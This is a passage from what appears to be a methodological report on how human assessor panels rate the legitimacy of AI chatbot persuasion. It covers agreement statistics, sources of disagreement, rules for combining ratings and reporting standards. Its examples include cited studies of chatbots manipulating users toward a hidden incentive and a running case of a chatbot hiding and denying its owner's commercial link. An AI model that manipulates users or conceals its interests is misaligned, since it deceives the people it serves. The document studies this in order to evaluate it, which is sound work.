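| C | 58 | 60 | 2 | None |
| D | 40 | 45 | 5 | 15 too low |

Only A overestimated how far the user moved. B has a gap of 20 points but guessed the user's score correctly, so any mistake she made was about herself. D has a small gap even though she underestimated the shift, which can happen when outsiders underestimate pressure. Researchers who looked only at the gap would wrongly treat B as biased and D as nearly accurate.

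One conversation is weak evidence even about A, since people do not use a scale from 0 to 100 with much precision and the user might have moved a few points without any conversation. The averages over the whole study are more useful. Suppose participants moved by 12 points on average, while assessors guessed 22 for them and predicted 4 for themselves. The average gap then divides into two parts:

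22 − 4 = (22 − 12) + (12 − 4) = 10 + 8.

The panel overestimated the participants' shift by 10 points. The other 8 points are the difference between how far the participants moved and how far the assessors think they would have moved themselves. This difference is a mistake only if the assessors resemble the participants. Experts on police technology who already know the error rates may be right to expect a small shift in themselves. Researchers can check by asking some people from the assessors' pool to talk to the chatbot and rate their support before and after.

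### Does the gap predict the verdict?

A simple comparison of gaps and verdicts would mislead, because a pushier chatbot could make assessors expect a larger shift and also deserve more failures. Researchers should therefore compare assessors who read the same transcript. One suitable model is

P(fail) = logit⁻¹(αᵢ + bOᵢⱼ + cSᵢⱼ).

Here Oᵢⱼ is how many points assessor j thinks conversation i moved the participant, and Sᵢⱼ is how many points she thinks it would have moved her. The term αᵢ gives each conversation its own baseline, so the measured shift needs no separate term, because it is the same for every assessor who reads a given transcript.

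Entering only the gap, O − S, forces c to equal −b, which assumes that an assessor's opinion of her own resistance matters exactly as much as her opinion of the participant's shift. Zhang recommends entering the two answers separately, as the reanalysis of the 13 censorship studies did. If b is positive and c is close to zero, verdicts depend on what assessors think happened to the participant. If c is negative, assessors who believe they would have resisted are stricter.

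Suppose b is 0.04 and c is zero. A and B predict the same score for themselves, but A thinks the user moved 20 points further than B does. If B has a 25% chance of failing the conversation, A's chance under the model is about 43%.

This still would not prove that A's belief caused her verdict. She may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative and then assumed that the manipulation had worked. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of the assessors, before they read anything, that participants in the study moved by 12 points on average. The figure is true and doesn't reveal anyone's individual score. If the informed assessors guess smaller shifts and fail fewer conversations than the others, assessors' beliefs about the size of the effect probably affect their verdicts. If they guess smaller shifts but fail just as many conversations, assessors are probably judging what the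 chatbot did.

To check separately whether assessors misjudge the method, the form could ask them which passage did most to change the user's mind. Researchers could then run the conversation on new participants, with and without that passage. If most assessors choose the question about the boy's parents, but the new participants move by 20 points with it and 18 without it, the assessors have misjudged the method.

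The wording of the two questions also matters. "How much would this influence you?" can refer to thinking, feeling or acting, and people may rate themselves as more influenced than others in one of these ways but less in another. In *The first-person effect*, Moser, Soucek and colleagues (2025) used mock advertisements with desirable aims. People said that the advertisements would prompt more thought in themselves than in others, but would change others' behaviour more than their own.

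The actual effects on attitudes and behaviour can differ too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. If the study measured support for the cameras from 0 to 100, assessors should guess a score on that scale, not whether the user would sign a petition.

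The order of the questions could also affect the answers, because switching from one's own perspective to someone else's takes effort. An assessor who has just said that she would end at 40 may adjust that number only slightly when she guesses where the participant would end. Half of the panel should therefore answer about the participant first.

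## How far assessors agree

Assessors who differ over police cameras, or over how gullible other people are, will sometimes rate the same conversation differently. Assessors with identical opinions will sometimes differ too, if one of them is tired or has misread the form. Researchers need to know how often assessors disagree before they combine ratings. The obvious measure, the share of transcripts on which two assessors give the same answer, can mislead because two people who had read nothing could still agree most of the time.

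### Correcting for luck

Suppose assessors A and B each read the same 200 transcripts and decide whether the influence was legitimate.

| | B: legitimate | B: not legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: legitimate | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| A: not legitimate | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

A and B agree on 150 transcripts, so their percentage agreement is 75%. But A says "legitimate" 75% of the time and B 70%. If both had chosen verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have said "legitimate" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the transcripts and "not legitimate" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would have agreed on 60% by chance.

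Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two assessors, measures how far they got beyond luck. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here, the assessors agreed on 75% of the transcripts, compared with the 60% expected by chance. That is 15 of the 40 percentage points possible above chance, or a kappa of about 0.38. If the transcripts are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.53, so even 200 transcripts give only a rough estimate.

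### When few conversations are bad

The same two assessors then read 200 transcripts from a better-behaved chatbot. They agree that 145 are "legitimate" and 5 are "not legitimate". Only A objects to 25 of the others, and only B objects to the remaining 25. They therefore agree on 150 transcripts, the same number as before.

This time each assessor says "legitimate" 85% of the time, so chance would produce 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% agreement. Kappa falls to 0.005 / 0.255, or about 0.02.

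Kappa drops so far while the percentage stays the same because A and B failed the same transcripts barely more often than they would have by chance. Each failed 30 transcripts, and 5 of these were the same. If they had chosen their 30 at random, they would have shared 4.5 on average. Researchers who know that A failed a transcript can therefore infer almost nothing about whether B did. If the panel's purpose is to find bad conversations, a kappa near zero is a fair measure of how well these two agree.

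Calculating agreement separately for each answer shows this more directly. In the first set, the two assessors gave 110 "not legitimate" ratings in total, and 60 of these (55%) matched the other assessor's rating. In the second set, only 10 of 60 did (17%). The rate for "legitimate" ratings was similar in both sets, at 83% and 85%. Readers can calculate any of these figures if a study publishes all four counts.

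Kappa can be useless in very small samples. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and flattery in voice conversations, a human coder and a language model labelled the same 19 cases. On one label they agreed 89.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.000 because the human had marked the label as present in every case, and kappa is always zero when only one rater varies. On two other labels neither rater varied, so kappa was undefined despite perfect agreement. On a fourth label kappa was 1, but only one case was positive, and kappa would have been 0 if the model had missed it.

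*The AI's Poker Face* also reports PABAK, an adjusted statistic that equals 2pₒ − 1 for two categories, so the 89.5% agreement becomes 0.789. PABAK is useful when kappa is unreliable, but it is 0.50 for both of the invented sets, so it would not show that A and B had stopped agreeing about which conversations were bad.

### Larger panels and rating scales

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two assessors. For each transcript, it takes every possible pair of assessors and finds the share of pairs that agree. If k of n assessors say "legitimate", this share is

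Pᵢ = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

With five assessors, a unanimous verdict gives 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.6, and a three-to-two split gives 0.4. The average of these values replaces pₒ in the formula for kappa. Chance agreement is calculated from all the ratings pooled, so if the share of "legitimate" ratings is p, pₑ is p² + (1 − p)². Because of the pooling, Fleiss's kappa for A and B's first set is 0.373, slightly below Cohen's 0.375.

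Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. For two categories, it gives almost the same answer as Fleiss's kappa. It has two practical advantages: it allows each assessor to rate only some of the transcripts, and it can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one.

The second advantage can make a large difference. Suppose two assessors rate four conversations from 1 to 5 for manipulation. One gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the other gives 2, 1, 5 and 4. They never give the same conversation the same number, so an alpha that treats the numbers as unordered labels is −0.17. An ordinal alpha, which accounts for how far apart two ratings are in rank, is 0.65. The assessors agree about which two conversations are more manipulative, but only the ordinal alpha reflects this.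 Readers therefore need to know which version a study used.

### What researchers have found

Two studies asked students whether a conversation between people contained manipulation. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used film dialogues and had three students judge each one. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor* and had five students judge each one.

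Studies of AI have usually asked a slightly different question. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In most versions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as getting the user to depend on it. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations. In *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers read three AI replies to the same question, one of them prompted to be manipulative, and picked the most and least manipulative. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers compared excerpts from political debates and chose the more persuasive speaker.

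| Study | What people judged | Who judged each item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a film dialogue contained manipulation | 3 students | Fleiss's kappa 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Whether a reality-show dialogue contained manipulation | 5 students | Fleiss's kappa 0.429 |
| Shen and colleagues | How manipulative a chatbot was, from 1 to 5 | 2 trained annotators | Alpha 0.61 |
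| Shen and colleagues | How far it pursued a hidden incentive, from 1 to 5 | 2 trained annotators | Alpha 0.80 |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | The order of three replies by manipulativeness | 3 crowd workers | Alpha 0.20 |
| Robinson and colleagues | Which of two debaters was more persuasive | 7 crowd workers | Alpha 0.188 |

None of these figures measures agreement about legitimacy. The first five rows concern manipulation or something close to it, and the last concerns how convincing a speaker sounded, which a panel on AI persuasion would not normally ask about.

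Wang and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.596 as moderate agreement. All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues and split two to one on the remaining 27%. Calculations from the published counts show that pairs of students agreed about 82% of the time, compared with about 55% expected by chance, which reproduces the reported kappa. The researchers began with 4,876 dialogues and kept 4,000 after a quality review. If the review removed some of the more contentious ones, agreement on the full set would have been lower.

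The *Survivor* annotators had training sessions and a reference manual, and were advised to label no more than 20 dialogues a day, yet they agreed with each other less than the film annotators did. Following several scheming contestants at once may be harder than following two film characters. But the studies also used different annotators and chose their dialogues differently, so we can't conclude that group conversations caused the gap.

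Agreement looks more encouraging for the real human–AI conversations, where alpha reached 0.61. The two annotators gave exactly the same manipulation rating to only 6 of the 17 conversations (35.3%), so many of their disagreements must have been small for alpha to be that high. With so few conversations, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 59%.

Agreement also depends on which conversations are chosen. Shen and colleagues drew their 17 from all the versions of the chatbot, including ones with no hidden incentive, and obvious contrasts between conversations make agreement easier. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative cues on difficult cases, using replies that an earlier automated check had flagged, so the set had no obvious negatives. On a small sample of these, experts and lay people had an alpha of −0.046, slightly worse than chance. They might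 not disagree this much about ordinary conversations, and two annotators might not reach 0.61 on a batch of borderline ones, so a panel needs to measure agreement on the same mixture of conversations that it will judge.

The most discouraging result comes from crowd workers who compared AI replies. They rated the reply written to manipulate as worse than the ordinary one 72% of the time, so on average they recognised the difference. But two workers agreed with each other only 59% of the time, about what chance would produce if each independently rated the manipulative reply as worse with 72% probability (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60%).

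### Narrow items and overall verdicts

In the conversations with a hidden incentive, the same two annotators rated both manipulation and whether the chatbot pursued its incentive. Their agreement score for the incentive was 0.80, and they gave identical ratings 76.5% of the time, more than twice as often as for manipulation. An annotator can point to the line in which a chatbot recommends a paid product, but to rate manipulation she also has to decide how much that line matters.

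An overall verdict on legitimacy adds further steps of this kind. Suppose two assessors agree that the facial recognition chatbot made one mild appeal to guilt and that it concealed its owner, which they both consider serious. One thinks the accurate error rates it gave outweigh the concealment, and the other thinks nothing could. They reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on all four narrower questions. Disagreement on those questions would usually make agreement on the verdict even less likely.

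Assessors sometimes reach the same verdict for different reasons. If one fails the conversation because of the guilt and the other because of the concealment, a form that collects only the verdict would count this as perfect agreement.

Assessors do not always agree more on narrow items, though. When Shen and colleagues' annotators named the tactic in each of 98 turns, alpha was only 0.47, lower than for the overall manipulation rating. Many tactics on their list overlapped, so two annotators could object to the same sentence for the same reason and still choose different labels. "Everyone in your field is doing this" could count as a threat to the user's status or as an appeal to popularity, and a warning about missing out could count as fear, scarcity or the framing of a loss.

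*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) found a similar problem with 41 labels for what people say when asking for charitable donations. An expert reviewed 100 labels that a language model had assigned and rejected 16, mostly because a closely related label fitted better, such as an appeal to empathy instead of emotion. According to the same paper, human annotators in Xuewei Wang and colleagues' 2019 work on charity dialogues had an alpha above 0.70 with only ten strategies to choose from. Having fewer options probably helped annotators agree, but it could also hide distinctions that matter.

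An average can also hide how well assessors agree on specific items. For *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts labelled the persuasive techniques in 53 AI replies. Kappa was 0.847 when the researchers pooled all the labels, but 0.597 when they averaged the kappas for each technique. Pooling gives more weight to common techniques, so the experts probably agreed less on rare ones. A panel that cares about a rare technique, such as inventing an emergency, needs the kappa for that technique.

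The most promising items are single yes-or-no questions with explicit exclusions. For example, the annotation form in *Inter-Agent Influence* counts an ultimatum as coercion and not also as persuasion. Without that rule, the same disagreement would recur in every transcript containing a threat. The rule doesn't settle whether an exaggerated warning is an ultimatum, and some cases like that will remain however detailed the instructions are.

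### Four causes of disagreement

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to test. If an assessor skims the transcript and overlooks the question about the missing boy's parents, she will probably give a different answer when she reads it again. Researchers can give each assessor some of the same transcripts a month later, in a new order, and see how often she disagrees with herself. The gap has to be long enough for her to forget her earlier answers. If assessors disagree with each other no more often than with themselves, they may all hold the same view and apply it inconsistently.

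A vague rubric produces more regular disagreements. For example, one assessor always counts a true but emotional story as an appeal to fear and another never does, because nobody has told them whether the danger has to be exaggerated. They will often quote the same sentence and label it differently. The *Survivor* annotators found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. It would be sensible to add examples of these last three, since telling a false denial from an honest one takes some knowledge of the facts.

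Rating scales can also be vague. In *CogManip* (2026), annotators gave total manipulation scores to AI dialogues, and some gave scores from 0 to 120 while others used a much narrower range. The researchers therefore rescaled each annotator's scores to have the same average and spread. This is reasonable if people differ only in how they use numbers, but an assessor who gives high scores may think that most of the dialogues are manipulative, and rescaling removes that opinion. The rescaled scores also can't be used to decide how many conversations are unacceptable, because every assessor has the same average.

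Assessors fill in missing context differently. If the file doesn't say who owns the chatbot, one assessor may assume it is a neutral public service and another that a company owns it. Both may be consistent and understand the rubric. As with disputes between supporters and opponents of the cameras, researchers can provide the missing fact and see whether the answers converge. Asking each assessor what she assumed would also help, especially when researchers don't know which fact is missing.

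Two assessors who know the same facts and understand the rubric may still disagree because their values differ. For example, they may disagree about whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to use guilt in a good cause. Each will probably give the same answer a month later and should treat similar cases similarly, so an assessor's other answers may make her verdict predictable. An assessor who objects to guilt when the topic is vaccines should tend to object to it when the topic is cameras.

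Researchers could estimate how much each cause contributes by changing one thing at a time. The table shows invented results from four batches of comparable transcripts.

| What assessors received | Transcripts on which a typical pair disagreed |
|---|---|
| The basic form | 25% |
| The form with clearer definitions and examples | 18% |
| The same, with a fact-check and the chatbot's instructions | 11% |
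| The same, with each assessor compared with her own earlier answers | 5% |

The clearer form removes 7 points of disagreement and the added context removes another 7. Assessors change their own answers on 5% of transcripts, which leaves about 6 points that seem to reflect lasting differences between people. These would include differences in values, but also anything else that stays the same about a person, such as an uncorrected misunderstanding of the form. Changing the order of the steps could also change the figures, because some assessors may need the context before they can understand the definitions.

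The drop from 25% to 18% also needs careful interpretation, because new definitions, like training, can replace the assessors' own idea of manipulation. If assessors say the new examples are wrong but follow them anyway, the researcher has increased agreement without resolving the dispute.

### Error or information

Some researchers treat disagreement between assessors as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. This makes sense when the question has a definite answer. If the chatbot said that the software makes one mistake in ten million scans, an assessor who says it didn't is wrong, whatever their outlook.

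Others treat disagreement as information about the conversation or the people judging it. If half the public thinks a remark was a guilt trip and half thinks it was a fair reminder, the most accurate result available may be that half object, and forcing everyone to agree would discard that result.

Low agreement by itself doesn't favour either view. Two large panels could each give every transcript 70% "legitimate" ratings for different reasons. In one, assessors might answer at random, without reading the transcripts properly, and choose "legitimate" 70% of the time. In the other, 70% of assessors might think persuasive chatbots are always acceptable, and the remaining 30% might think they never are. Fleiss's kappa would be about zero in both panels, even though everybody in the second has a firm opinion.

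The reason is visible in another way of writing the statistic. For a large panel, if pᵢ is the share of assessors who would call conversation i legitimate and p̄ is the average of these shares, Fleiss's kappa is approximately

κ ≈ Var(pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

Kappa is therefore high when the share varies widely between conversations, and zero when every conversation gets the same share. It doesn't measure whether the same people object each time, so researchers have to look at individual assessors to find that out.

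A third panel could have the same 70% average if its assessors all passed 60% of the conversations, all failed another 20%, and split evenly on each of the remaining 20%. Kappa would then be 0.16 / 0.21, or about 0.76. The disagreement would be easy to interpret because it is confined to a fifth of the conversations, which researchers can read to see what they have in common.

Robinson and colleagues argue that their low alpha reflects the subjectivity of persuasiveness, not noise, and note that their overall ranking of debaters was stable. But noisy judgments would also produce a stable ranking, given enough data. They collected 9,702 judgments of 22 debaters, and if each crowd worker slightly preferred the better speaker and otherwise guessed, the guesses would largely average out. Each worker made only three comparisons, too few to check whether that worker's tastes were consistent. Persuasiveness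 may well be subjective, but neither the low alpha nor the stable ranking shows that it is.

Eshuijs and colleagues give two explanations for their low figures. They think subtle manipulation is ambiguous, and they note that chance agreement was already high because most people picked the same kind of reply. The second is correct, but it doesn't explain why actual agreement didn't exceed chance. Ambiguity doesn't obviously explain this either. If some questions had been ambiguous and others clear, the workers would have agreed more on the clear ones, and alpha would have risen.

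A simpler possibility is that the questions were too similar. Each included a reply that the researchers had prompted to be manipulative, so the intended answer was always the same and there was little real variation for alpha to measure. The exceptions could then be scattered mistakes or personal differences, which are impossible to tell apart without repeated ratings from the same people. Including some questions where none of the replies was manipulative would also have made the study more informative.

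A panel study can more easily tell whether disagreement between assessors is error or information if it is designed to do so. Disagreement looks like error when assessors contradict their own earlier answers, miss facts plainly in the transcript, or give reasons that don't match their ratings. It looks like information when they repeat their answers, quote the same lines, and divide in the same way over similar conversations. Most panels will probably have some of each. Deleting the ratings of everyone who disagrees with the majority would remove both, and would raise the published agreement even if the remaining assessors were no more careful.

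### Agreement and accuracy

If a question has one right answer, disagreement limits how accurate assessors can be. When two assessors disagree on 25% of transcripts, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, however. Two assessors who agree on 95% of transcripts could have an average accuracy of 97.5%, or of only 2.5% if they are wrong whenever they agree.

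Assessors may well make the same mistakes because they read the same file. If the file leaves out the chatbot's link to the camera company, all five may pass a conversation they would have failed had they known about the link. Badly chosen training examples may also teach them all the same crude rule, such as one against emotional stories. If they all apply it consistently, kappa can be 1 no matter how poor the verdicts are.

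The debate study may be an example of people sharing a preference that a different standard does not support. Robinson and colleagues compared the crowd's ranking of 22 debaters (13 students and nine versions of AI systems) with a ranking based on who won under formal rules of argument. The crowd put all nine AI versions above every student, but the students were competitive under the formal rules. Fluent writing may have impressed the crowd more than sound reasoning did. The formal ranking is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a speaker could lose by conceding, which favored stubborn debaters over those who admitted a good point.

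Some ways of collecting ratings also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Two experts labelled persuasive techniques independently for *Spontaneous Persuasion*, but the reported kappas measure their agreement after they had discussed and resolved disagreements. The discussion may have corrected real mistakes, or the more confident expert may have won. Researchers have to calculate agreement before the raters talk to each other if they want to know how far the raters agree independently.

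Showing people an existing answer can have the same effect. The expert who confirmed 84 of 100 labels in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* was checking a model's choices, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose it independently. *Inter-Agent Influence* uses a better order, in which annotators answer questions about the conversation before they see the automatic scorer's findings.

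## Combining ratings into a panel verdict

In the running example, three of the five assessors object to the facial recognition conversation because the chatbot hid who sells the cameras. The other two accept it because the error rates were accurate and answered the user's main objection. Whether the conversation passes depends on how the researchers combine the ratings.

### One split panel under six rules

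Suppose the assessors also scored the influence from 1 (wholly unacceptable) to 5 (wholly acceptable), and the three who object each gave it a 2 while the two who accept it each gave it a 5. The last column of the table describes a different batch, in which each assessor has a 30% chance of objecting to each conversation.

| Rule | The split conversation | Conversations that fail in the other batch |
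|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough to fail | Fails | 83% |
| Majority | Fails | 16% |
| Supermajority: four must object | Passes | 3% |
| Unanimity: all five must object | Passes | 0.2% |
| Mean score: below 3 fails | Passes, with 3.2 | Depends on the scores |
| Reported distribution | No verdict: three of five object | No verdict: 30% of ratings are objections |

The majority and the mean disagree because a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Only under the mean can two enthusiasts outweigh three mild critics. "Unanimity" is also ambiguous. If it means that all five must accept a conversation before it passes, this is the rule in the first row, and the split conversation fails.

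Some researchers discard every item on which the raters disagree. Wang and colleagues published two versions of their film dialogues, one with majority labels for the whole set and one with only the dialogues on which all three students agreed. The share labelled manipulative is 70% in the first and 69% in the second, but the published ratios imply that the majority found manipulation in about three quarters of the discarded dialogues. A panel that discarded split conversations could lose many that most of its assessors objected to.

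For some of the film dialogues, a majority also seems to have agreed on the verdict but not on the reason. Wang and colleagues gave a dialogue a technique label only if at least two students had chosen that technique. In the majority version, 70% of dialogues count as manipulative but only 54% have a technique label, which suggests that no two students chose the same technique in nearly a quarter of the manipulative ones. Researchers should therefore count votes on each item of the form as well as on the verdict.

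### Matching the rule to the purpose

If the purpose is to screen for harm, one or two objections should be enough to send a conversation to a second reader. If 60% of potential assessors would object to a conversation, a panel of five has a 32% chance of passing it under a majority rule, but only a 1% chance of raising no objections. The lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If each assessor objects to 5% of harmless conversations, 23% of those will get at least one objection.

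Requiring a supermajority for a "fail" makes more sense when that verdict has serious consequences, such as a public accusation against a company, because one or two unusually strict assessors can't produce it on their own.

Researchers have to decide which rate they want to estimate. In the batch where everyone has a 30% chance of objecting, the average share of objections is 30%. The share of conversations that most people would object to is zero, since only about 30% of the whole pool would object to any one of them. The majority rule gives 16%, which matches neither rate and comes entirely from small panels that happen to contain three objectors.

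The choice of rule for combining ratings can reverse a comparison between two chatbots. Suppose two of five assessors object to every conversation with the first chatbot. All five object to 30% of the conversations with the second, and none object to the rest. The first chatbot gets more objections on average (40% of ratings against 30%), but under a majority rule it never fails, while the second fails in 30% of conversations. Researchers who compare systems should publish the full distribution of objections for each, which would show here that the first chatbot has a mild, constant problem and the second has an occasional serious one.

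### How many assessors

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If ρ is the reliability of one assessor, the reliability of the average of k assessors is

ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Here reliability means how closely, after a correction for chance, a second set of k assessors from the same pool would reproduce the result. Assessors A and B had a kappa of 0.375 on their first set of transcripts. Treating that as the reliability of one assessor, five give

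(5 × 0.375) / (1 + 4 × 0.375) = 1.875 / 2.5 = 0.75.

Seven assessors would give a panel reliability of 0.81, and fifteen would give 0.90. For 200 conversations, fifteen assessors would mean 3,000 ratings, compared with 1,000 for five. For the better-behaved chatbot, where kappa was only 0.02, reaching 0.75 would take about 150 assessors per conversation, so it would be wiser to improve the rating form.

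The formula has predicted reliability well in practice. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) examined 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. In a new set of ratings collected for the paper, the formula's predictions from only two ratings per pair closely matched the measured reliability for every group size up to 13.

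However, this applies to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes, so the 0.75 applies to the share of assessors who object, not to the pass or fail verdict that researchers derive from it. Majority votes are least stable on conversations that divide assessors. If 60% of the assessor pool would object, a new panel of five would reverse a "fail" about a third of the time, and a new panel of fifteen about a fifth of the time.

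Researchers who want only an overall rate may need fewer assessors per conversation and more conversations. With a 30% objection rate, a reliability of 0.375 and equally lenient assessors, rating 200 conversations five times each gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, while rating 1,000 conversations once each gives 1.4. They would still need several ratings of some conversations to measure agreement.

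### Errors that the whole panel shares

Extra assessors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) explains that a majority vote can remove occasional random errors but can amplify a bias the raters share.

Suppose a question has a right answer and each assessor independently has a 70% chance of finding it. The majority on a panel of five will be right 84% of the time. If the file omits the chatbot's link to the camera company, and this lowers each assessor's chance to 30%, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Enlarging the panel to fifteen would make its verdicts more consistent but reduce that figure to 5%.

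The Spearman–Brown formula cannot detect a shared bias, because a second panel with the same bias would reproduce the result. It also assumes that all assessors are equally reliable and that every pair is equally correlated. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five language models from different companies and calls the estimate an upper bound because of this assumption. The estimate for a panel of lawyers and crowd workers might also be an upper bound.

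### Weighting assessors by their errors

A majority vote counts careful and careless assessors equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that weights them differently, in order to recover what *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as patients' "true response" from recorded answers. The model gives each item one hidden true label and each rater a table of error rates. Researchers know neither at the start, so they estimate them in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom and engagement, sets out the steps. For a panel, they would be:

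1. Guess the true label of each conversation from the ratings, for instance by majority.
2. Compare each assessor's ratings with these guesses, and estimate how often she fails bad conversations and how often she fails good ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each conversation is to be bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In the split conversation, suppose the model estimates that the three objectors each fail 80% of bad conversations but also 40% of good ones. The two who accepted it each pass 95% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones. If 30% of all conversations are bad, the odds that this one is bad are

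(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.4)³ × (0.3 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.34,

which is a probability of about 25%. The model would pass a conversation that the majority failed, because objections from people who often object to good conversations are weak evidence.

The multiplication is valid only if assessors' errors are independent given the true label. Five assessors who tended to make the same mistakes would agree with each other, and the model would estimate low error rates for all of them.

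The larger problem is that the model assumes a single true label exists. That is reasonable for "Did the chatbot deny any link with the seller?" but much less so for "Was the influence acceptable?" Suppose four assessors think a chatbot may hide who owns it if its facts are accurate, and the fifth disagrees. Even if she applies her standard perfectly, the first step will label those conversations good, the second will record her moral objections as errors, and the third will give them less weight. The method suits only the narrow factual items, and only when each assessor has rated enough conversations for her estimated error rates to be reliable.

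### Keeping groups of assessors apart

A majority vote has a milder form of the same fault. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people whose experience matters to a question may be rare on crowd-work platforms, so other raters will outvote them. Older adults can have distinct views on remarks about ageing, for example, but most crowd workers are younger.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose choosing openly whose votes count. Their system learns to predict whether each annotator would label a new online comment toxic. The person running it then sets the makeup of a jury, say six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts each member's vote, and combines the results. It also shows who dissented and finds the smallest change in makeup that would reverse the decision.

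When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, they gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their representation in a large existing dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The composition of a jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new classifications were better, and choosing the jurors remains a value judgment.

Gordon and colleagues also criticise the bare distribution, because "40% object" leaves out who objects and why. In the earlier example where the chatbot lied about its owner, one of five lay assessors and four of five specialists said that the user had not changed her mind freely. If these shares hold in larger pools, a majority of a random panel of three lay people and two specialists would say so 35% of the time. Replacing one lay person with a specialist raises the chance to 65%. Reporting "20% of lay people and 80% of specialists"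 avoids making the result depend so heavily on who fills one seat.

A panel study can do this without predicting anyone's vote, as long as it recruits enough people from each group. Predicted votes are cheaper, but a model trained on comments would need to be tested again on persuasive conversations.

### Letting assessors talk

So far, the assessors have worked alone. A discussion could help if one of them has missed the line in which the chatbot denies its link to the seller, because another could point it out. But it could also let one confident assessor persuade the rest.

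The best evidence on annotators comes from *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence expressed a relation such as a person having lived in a place. Those who disagreed then discussed the case by text in groups of two or three. Each could keep their original answer, change it, or call the case irresolvable.

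Across 308 groups, workers were less likely to resolve a disagreement when they attributed it to personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. Those who did reach agreement often said that someone had pointed out an overlooked detail or a false assumption. Discussion therefore seems better at correcting misreadings than at settling differences in standards, which makes it a poor way to get a single answer about acceptability.

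Groups were also more likely to agree when some members wrote much more than others. This could be because a member who had spotted a detail explained it at length, or because a talkative member kept arguing until the others gave in.

Experiments on accuracy have had mixed results. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that pooling the answers of several small discussion groups was more accurate than the usual method of averaging independent answers. But the study used general-knowledge questions, where members can easily recognise a correct answer.

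Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found no such benefit. People read two AI models arguing about a little-known scientific topic, chose a side, and then talked in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Carro and colleagues also reanalysed existing answers using majority voting and report a larger gain, from 43.1% accuracy before the debates to 62.5% after them. But individuals in the same data reached 61.3% after reading the debates, so voting added little to the final figure.

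Discussion can also make a panel more extreme. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found that deliberation in mock juries raised high ratings of how severely to punish someone and lowered low ones. A panel that starts out mildly critical of a chatbot might end up condemning it without learning anything new.

Requiring consensus probably adds to the danger. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one language model discuss a case, the copy in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time when it was free to dissent and 54% of the time when the group had to agree. People may respond differently, but Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their assessments more and felt more confident in it.

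A panel can get most of the benefit of discussion while still using private ratings, collected first, as the official verdict. Assessors then discuss only disputed facts, quote the lines they rely on, and rate again privately. If four people change their answers after hearing the fifth, the five new ratings are closer to one judgment than to five, so the Spearman–Brown formula no longer applies to them. Researchers who want to study discussion should give the same transcript to several separate groups and count each group once.

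### What to publish with a verdict

Someone who reads only "the conversation failed" can't tell whether a different rule would have passed it. A report of a panel verdict should include:

- the exact question, the standard and any training examples
- how many assessors rated each conversation, how the researchers recruited them, and whom they excluded
- what the assessors saw, and in what order
- the number of assessors who chose each answer, for the verdict and for each narrower item
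- the rule for combining ratings, whether the researchers fixed it in advance, and how many verdicts change under the other plausible rules
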